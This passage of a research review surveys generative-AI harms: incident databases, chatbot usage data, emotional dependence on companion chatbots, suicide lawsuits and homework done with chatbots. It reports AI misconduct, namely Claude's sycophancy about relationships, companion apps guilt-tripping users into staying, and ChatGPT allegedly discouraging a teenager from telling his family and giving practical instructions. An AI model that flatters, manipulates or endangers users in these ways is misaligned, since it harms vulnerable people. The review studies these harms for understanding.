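*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 reports of incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The reports came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two researchers separately labelled who was harmed in each case, what the harm was and what had gone wrong, then settled every disagreement.

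The recorded incidents included 301 failures in how someone used AI, 118 in development and evaluation, 112 in design, and 9 in release. One incident could have several failures. Malicious use was by far the most common, with 198 cases. Many of these involved deepfakes, such as a fake video call from a company's boss, a false clip of a politician, or a pornographic image of a real person. Another 80 cases involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, including students cheating and businesses using AI images instead of hiring an artist. Hallucination was the most common failure in development, with 56 cases.

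This is the best statistical support for the critics' view that harm depends on use, but it is limited by how Li and colleagues labelled incidents. They recorded the failure that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, meaning the last one in the chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to this practice when they proposed structural risk. A criminal's impersonation of a chief executive on video is counted as a failure of use, but the criminal also needed a model that could copy a face and a voice, which he would not have had a few years earlier. The count therefore can't show that capability matters less than use.

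Some cases involve both kinds of failure. When lawyers gave courts information that a chatbot had made up, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyers, who hadn't checked the information. Either a more accurate model or more careful lawyers would have prevented the harm.

Most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used the AI system. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability, because the people who benefit take little of the risk. A user who gets bad answers can complain or switch to a rival product, but a schoolgirl shown in a fake nude picture may have no recourse except a slow lawsuit. A safety test that measures how well a model's responses serve its user could also easily overlook the harm to her.

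An earlier study found nearly the reverse. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 639 incident reports covering every kind of AI. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which has made it easy to produce fakes of other people. That is plausible, but the two teams also used different sets of incidents and methods, which may explain some of the gap. Both teams traced most incidents to the human interaction layer (who uses a system, for what, and with what result). Weidinger's team found that few safety evaluations covered this layer.

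### What never becomes an incident

Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it should be sudden. A pupil who gradually stops learning to write, or someone who sees friends a little less each month because a chatbot is easier company, has no such event to report. Li and colleagues name declining critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation as harms that would mostly affect users and that incident reports are unlikely to capture. If researchers could count these harms, they might find that users bear much more of the total.

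Other cases stay out of incident records because people hide them. An employee who passes off a chatbot's report as her own has good reason to keep quiet, and journalists don't hear about a pupil who gets away with submitting a chatbot's essay. To find out how common this is, researchers have to ask people directly, as the Pew Research Center does in its surveys of teenagers.

Prevented disasters are missing too. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but someone outside the company has to learn about them first. If a chatbot refuses to help a would-be terrorist grow a virus and he gives up, no newspaper will report it. Developers have little incentive to publish problems they find during testing, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that both developers and users report too little.

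The number of incidents depends heavily on what a database counts. The AI Incident Database recorded 265 for 2024, its highest yearly total at the time, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in July 2026. It finds them by processing more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One entry that month, an open letter from economists warning about job losses, may well count as a hazard, but it had not hurt anyone.

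Incident counts alone also can't show whether an hour spent with a chatbot has become more or less dangerous. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that incident reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 passed the 2024 total within ten months. Deepfake scams and delusions linked to chatbots were both increasing. But the number of people using AI grew enormously over the same years, and so did press coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

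A count also gives every case the same weight. One incident in the AI Incident Database is a Google image search for chief executives in which the first woman to appear, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll. An epidemic that killed a million people would also count as one incident. The database labels a case a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known one, so a thousand people harmed by one chatbot in the same way may not be counted as a thousand incidents. Severity is sometimes a guess, too. When a report was unclear about what had happened, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

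Incident records can show that a kind of harm is real and how it works, but they are a poor basis for ranking it against other harms. They support giving fraud more attention, because its victims notice and complain. They are almost useless for deciding whether dependence on chatbots deserves more attention or less.

### What adults use chatbots for

Usage data fill part of this gap, since they cover people who never make the news. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of consumer use, was a collaboration between OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. Software classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer product without any researcher reading them. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent of the total, and nearly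 80 per cent of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 per cent of messages. A Harvard Business Review article had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it drew on posts from forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to describe help with personal problems than help with routine work. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10 per cent of messages, and rose and fell with the school year.

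The measured share of emotional use depends on how messages are classified. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts messages by intent and classes about 11 per cent as "Expressing". These messages neither ask for information nor request a piece of work, and they include play and small talk as well as personal reflection. Someone could quote 11 per cent to make emotional use look common or 1.9 per cent to make it look rare.

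Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of them. Even the smaller figure, 1.9 per cent, is therefore about 50 million messages a day. The analysis left out minors, so it can't show how many children confide in ChatGPT or have it do their homework.

Anthropic got a similar result for its chatbot, Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classifies 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as "affective", meaning that someone came to Claude with an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. People tended to sound slightly more cheerful by the end of affective conversations, although Anthropic points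 out that their words don't necessarily show how they felt, then or later.

Small errors can distort a category this rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in a hundred ordinary conversations as affective, those mistakes would make up a third of the 2.9 per cent. Anthropic checked the labels against human judgement on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and the two agreed on the type of conversation 84 per cent of the time (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025).

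The study also did not cover the harms that worry critics most. Anthropic excluded delusions and extreme use, had no data on the same people over time, and did not analyse individual users, which it admits makes emotional dependence difficult to study. Claude isn't built for companionship, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the same analysis of a product that sells virtual girlfriends would give very different results.

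### Messages, people and hours

Survey figures are much higher. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, a quarter used them every day, and 4 per cent used them almost constantly. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Companionship, at 4 per cent, was the least common use listed in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

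These percentages include the half of adults who don't use chatbots. Among those who do, about one in five has used a chatbot for emotional support and about one in twelve for companionship. Four per cent of American adults is more than 10 million people. But the question was whether people "ever" use chatbots for these purposes, so someone who asked for comfort once counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot every night. Some people may be too embarrassed to admit that they use chatbots for companionship.

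Pew's 10 per cent and Anthropic's 2.9 per cent can both be right, because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. An invented example shows how far apart such figures can be. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot:

- Ninety of them have ten practical conversations a week, each five minutes long.
- Nine do the same, except that one of their ten conversations is about something that upset them.
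- One lonely man has 20 conversations a week, all of them emotional and each an hour long.

Ten per cent of these people use the chatbot for emotional support. Their emotional conversations make up 29 of the 1,010 conversations (2.9 per cent) but about 20 per cent of all the time people spend with the chatbot. One man accounts for nearly all of the time spent on emotional conversations.

The share of people shows how many could be at risk, while a typical exchange is better judged from the share of conversations. Hours per person, especially among the heaviest users, would be the most useful figure for studying dependence, but companies publish it least. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of ChatGPT's output goes to a small group of "power users". Counting conversations can hide these people, because some users keep a single conversation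 going indefinitely, and a relationship of many months then counts once.

Anthropic checked whether a few heavy users dominated its sample, and found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category. A handful of people therefore don't account for the 2.9 per cent. But the figure is weak evidence of how often anyone talks to Claude, since a random sample of conversations includes only some of each person's. OpenAI has since published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. These are closer to the data needed for a threat model of dependence because they count people rather than conversations.

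### Company records in 2026

Newer data from Anthropic come closer to counting people. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them by unique user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6 per cent of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This category includes questions about debt, medication and job offers, so the figure doesn't show that emotional use has doubled since 2025. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these conversations, and relationships for 12 per cent.

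Anthropic also measured sycophancy in these conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them overall but in 25 per cent of those about relationships, for instance by agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story. It was sycophantic more often when the user argued back. Anthropic built practice scenarios from these patterns to train its next models, and in a deliberately difficult test Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, but this is an example of the third position, in which a developer uses evidence about use to decide which propensity to test for and correct.

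Anthropic chose the questions in both studies, and outsiders usually can't check the answers. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, by the journalist Eileen Guo, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate what the companies publish. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public project that collects and analyses real conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of its data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. If the new figure is right, wrong answers about contracts or tax bills could do damage more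 often than threat models based on casual use would assume.

The outside researchers never saw the conversations. Claude read them, answered the researchers' questions about each one, and grouped the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that this method can exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault every time. Anthropic also withheld or edited groups that described how people got around its safeguards. In the Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), those groups made up about 4 per cent of the conversations the company reviewed. Losing that material is a serious problem for research on misuse, though a minor one for a study of collaboration.

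The records have a larger gap that Anthropic can't fill. The Stanford sample came only from consumer accounts, and no company logs what people do with models they download to their own computers. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was always built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. One of the most common ways of harming someone with generative AI therefore appears in the incident databases but is almost absent from the usage data.

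## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

Emotional conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but they could still do serious harm if they mostly involve people who are already struggling. Usage data can't show whether that is the case, so the evidence comes from experiments, surveys that follow people over time, OpenAI's own estimates and the accounts of bereaved families.

### From Replika to ChatGPT

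In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of them had worried about Replika at the time. When the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

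Character.AI, another popular service, offers chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists. But most people who want company from a chatbot use a general-purpose product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Of those who had used AI this way, 68 per cent used general-purpose products like ChatGPT and 5 per cent used products made for companionship. The overall share is much higher than in Pew's American survey, which may be because Pew asked a narrower question.

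People's reasons for using a chatbot can also change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationships with chatbots in their own words, then asked again about a year later. Of the 331 who answered both times and still used chatbots, 173 described some form of companionship the first time and 217 did the second time.

### Why people grow attached

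The usual explanation of emotional dependence starts with a lonely person and a chatbot that is warm, agrees with them, remembers what they say and is always available. Talking to it is easier than talking to people, so they come back. If they then see less of their friends, they become lonelier, and the chatbot becomes more appealing.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four general-purpose chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each validated the user in more than half of its messages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) warned that a model that remembers key details could be compelling to use but also encourage dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises interviews and other research on Replika, whose users described an always-present companion and reported intense loss when the company changed it. The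 risk is greater for someone with no other support, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

Some companies also make it hard for users to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of the apps replied to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as trying to make users feel guilty, and these replies kept people talking longer.

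The strength of users' attachment became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects the protests, including one from a user who insisted that their companion, Rui, wasn't Rui without GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the strong backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore the old model for paying users. Because the protesters are self-selected, their messages show how deep attachment can be, but not how common it is.

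### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

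By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might have contributed.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice, including the expressive one, were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. These advantages faded among the heaviest users. Discussing personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than choosing topics freely.

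These comparisons are a little weaker than they look because the chatbot's design affected how long people used it. People in the expressive voice group used it for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four in the text group. By comparing only people with equal usage, the researchers lost some of the benefit of random assignment.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. This doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

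Participants in the trial also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for several hours every night.

### Making a model warmer

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth more directly. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

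At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people who talked to the warm versions were on average about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference in sadness grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people keep wanting even as they enjoy them less.

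This is good evidence that warmth increased attachment, because users were randomly assigned to the warm models. It also shows that a developer can increase attachment without making a model more capable. In a separate check, the adjustment hardly affected how coherently the model wrote, and users did not find the warm versions more helpful.

The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, however, and the warmest put some people off. Access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model, so memory mattered less than the usual explanation suggests.

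Kirk and colleagues found that chatbot design can create attachment, but they found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health after four weeks. Attachment isn't a harm in itself, since people are also sad when a good television series ends. The trial doesn't show whether months of attachment would damage someone's life.

### Relief from loneliness

Some studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) asked people to rate their loneliness before and after they talked to a companion chatbot each day for a week. Their scores fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6, and they underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also declined gradually in a control group, and the researchers suggested this might be because people experienced the study's daily check-ins as a form of care.

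A fair test of whether companion chatbots are habit-forming needs a comparison activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used word games and predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Most people can evidently try a companion chatbot for three weeks without getting hooked, but a trial of this size would probably miss a problem that affected one person in a thousand.

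Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more symptoms of problematic use. That combination might leave a housebound widower better off overall but do far more harm than good to a 15-year-old who hasn't yet learned how to make friends. An average across both would hide this difference.

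### The heaviest users

If the harm is concentrated in a few people, researchers need to study those people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. They focused on the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

Even in this group of about 6,000 people, most showed any particular cue in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed some cues in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users stayed about the same or became less emotional, while a small number became more emotional. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increases.

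Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who kept it up had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being.

Most of this link ran through time spent with other people, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Zhang and colleagues measured everything in standard deviations, a unit of how much people typically differ from one another. Someone one unit higher in chatbot use was about 0.17 units lower in time spent with people in person. Someone one unit higher in time with people was about 0.14 units higher in well-being. Multiplying the two gives the link through lost company:

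−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is a tiny average effect, though it could combine no effect on most people with a large one on a few.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which changed first. Chatbots might have replaced people's friends, or people who had lost their friends might have turned to chatbots. Lonely people do seem to be drawn to these products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that in research on students who used a chatbot built on GPT-3, about 90 per cent were lonely, far more than among comparable students. Paying a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month could separate the two explanations.

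### How a tiny share becomes a million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The table shows that number multiplied by the shares reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
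|---|---|---|
| **Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| **Possible signs of psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| **Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Adding the three numbers would double-count people who show more than one sign. False positives could also inflate shares this small, as they could with Anthropic's figure for emotional conversations. OpenAI warned about such errors and said its estimates might change substantially.

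The numbers could also be too low because some people hide their distress. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They cited studies estimating that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

The count doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and some of them may have told ChatGPT because they had nobody else to tell. ChatGPT may have talked some of them out of suicide.

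The figures are still useful to a developer because they show that a failure in even a small fraction of these conversations would affect thousands of people. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. On a deliberately hard test of emotional reliance, the updated model met the company's standards 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. These standards are a matter of judgement, though, and clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

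OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), but did not update the weekly shares. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, so it can recognise a dangerous request that would look harmless by itself. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50 per cent. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover a user who is in no immediate danger but slowly stops seeing friends.

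### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and gave him practical instructions in its last messages.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and offered to help him write a note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations but denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused his death. The chat records can establish what the chatbot wrote, but not whether he would have lived if it had written something else.

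The best-known case against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a fictional character, and that the company had designed it to keep him hooked. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, assuming for the purposes of that ruling that the facts were as she described them. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so the case ended without a verdict on what caused his death.

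OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, and more complaints followed. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) reports on a man who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several American states were investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users, though neither lawsuits nor investigations are findings of harm.

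*The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Like other incident records, these cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how common it is.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even if every reply is kind and sensible, a user may confide in a chatbot instead of a person who would have intervened. A test of the chatbot's answers could miss this risk.

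### Too many conversations to read

People at OpenAI can step in when the model fails, but only in a few cases. OpenAI has said a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

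People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, or roughly 1.3 million a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so OpenAI would need about 450 reviewers every day just to read them once, without the surrounding conversation.

OpenAI therefore relies mostly on software, which can also fail. The company introduced alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that this system failed.

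### A warning about the voice

OpenAI had some warning that people would become attached to its chatbots. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports, in a section on emotional reliance, that some people in early testing used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless but wanted to study what would happen over longer periods. It also said people might need less human contact, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships.

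The evidence so far doesn't support the card's suggestion that the model's new human-like voice might increase the risk, though this was a reasonable guess from its capabilities. In the trial with MIT, people who typed were slightly more dependent than people who spoke for the same amount of time. The alarming conversations of 2025 became common after updates that made ChatGPT more flattering and more likely to prolong conversations. GPT-4o's abilities were enough to show that users could become attached, but not that the chatbot's personality would matter more than its voice.

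The way people used chatbots gave a better clue to the risks. In 2020, after OpenAI's researchers saw how people relied on Replika, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later told *The New York Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

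OpenAI's 2024 warning about voice mode led to the trial and the study of heavy users, but the company was slow to turn it into safeguards. In spring 2025 its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company was still working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. In October, more than a year after the warning, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

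The company also had a commercial reason to keep its chatbot friendly. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

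## Homework done by chatbots

A teacher who sets an essay on *Macbeth* wants her pupils to learn by writing it, and she wants to find out what they have learned. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay defeats both purposes, because he skips the writing he would have learned from and is marked on the chatbot's work.

Like emotional dependence, this harm involves no attacker and no malfunction, which helps explain why the early threat models barely mentioned it. It differs in that it doesn't usually start with a vulnerable user.

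### How many students do it

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Fifty-four per cent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10 per cent did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In 2024, 26 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but that question covered only ChatGPT.

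"Help" includes researching a topic and tidying up a pupil's own writing, so the 54 per cent figure isn't a rate of cheating. Pew also found that 59 per cent of teenagers think students at their school regularly use chatbots to cheat. This doesn't show how many students cheat, because many respondents could have the same few classmates in mind.

Other surveys suggest that use is still growing and is at least as common elsewhere. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that the share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 per cent between May and December 2025. In Britain, *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94 per cent of 1,054 undergraduates used generative AI to help with work that counted towards their degree.

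Cheating is harder to count. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of American high school students have found little change since before ChatGPT in how many admit to using AI dishonestly. Surveys designed to make the admission less embarrassing put the figure at 20 to 34 per cent of college students, but some of those students may have cheated only once. Many pupils may not know whether they are cheating. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) that teachers and students struggle to say where acceptable use ends. K-12 Dive reports that only about one in three American secondary pupils told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule.

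### An experiment in Turkish classrooms

To find out how chatbots affect learning, researchers have to test students after taking the chatbot away. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

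The researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups, which differed only in the help pupils had during practice. The first had textbooks and notes. The second also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, which behaved much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor version of the same chatbot, with hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. The instructions also included each problem's solution and pupils' common mistakes.

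The table shows the scores out of 100, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| **Textbooks and notes only** | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| **Plain chatbot** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| **Tutor version** | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice sessions than pupils without AI, and 17 per cent lower in the exam. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but had little effect on exam scores.

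When Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But where the chatbot tended to reason badly about a practice problem, pupils did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem. The researchers therefore think it more likely that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that would have prepared them for the exam than that its wrong answers misled them. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less.

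The exam came right after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what pupils remembered a month later. The tutor version had both the hints and the correct solutions, so the trial also can't separate their effects.

### When a chatbot helps

An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On an immediate test without AI, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that gap could fairly easily be due to chance. Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the early gain, but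 nobody did so during the second.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they kept some of their advantage. About 9 per cent, or roughly six people, had it do the work. Graders rated this group's first essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later, when they had to write alone. The group was very small, and its members chose for themselves how to use AI.

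Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments in which researchers steered students towards a particular way of using the same tool, and found six. In four of them, students did better on later tests when something pushed them to keep thinking, such as a chatbot that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. In the other two, such a push made no clear difference.

They also combined the results of 14 earlier trials and found a modest average gain from AI. Many of those trials tested chatbots adapted for teaching, so the average is little evidence of how a pupil does alone with ChatGPT. The quality of research in this field is also uneven. A widely noticed review of 51 studies claimed that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning, but the journal has since retracted it, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

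The time limit in the American trial matters most for interpreting the gain. Students with AI had little else to do with the minutes they saved, so they spent more time reading. At home, students can spend the time they save on something other than schoolwork.

### What happens at home

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied students who chose their own tools and hours. They followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, during which the share using AI rose from almost zero to about 80 per cent. They compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with the results of students who never started.

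Within about six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Their scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell more slowly, and the full loss of 18 to 24 per cent appeared only after two years. A trial of a few weeks would miss most of these effects.

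The losses came mostly from the four in five AI users who finished their homework implausibly fast and still got high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students performed about as well in exams as students who didn't use AI.

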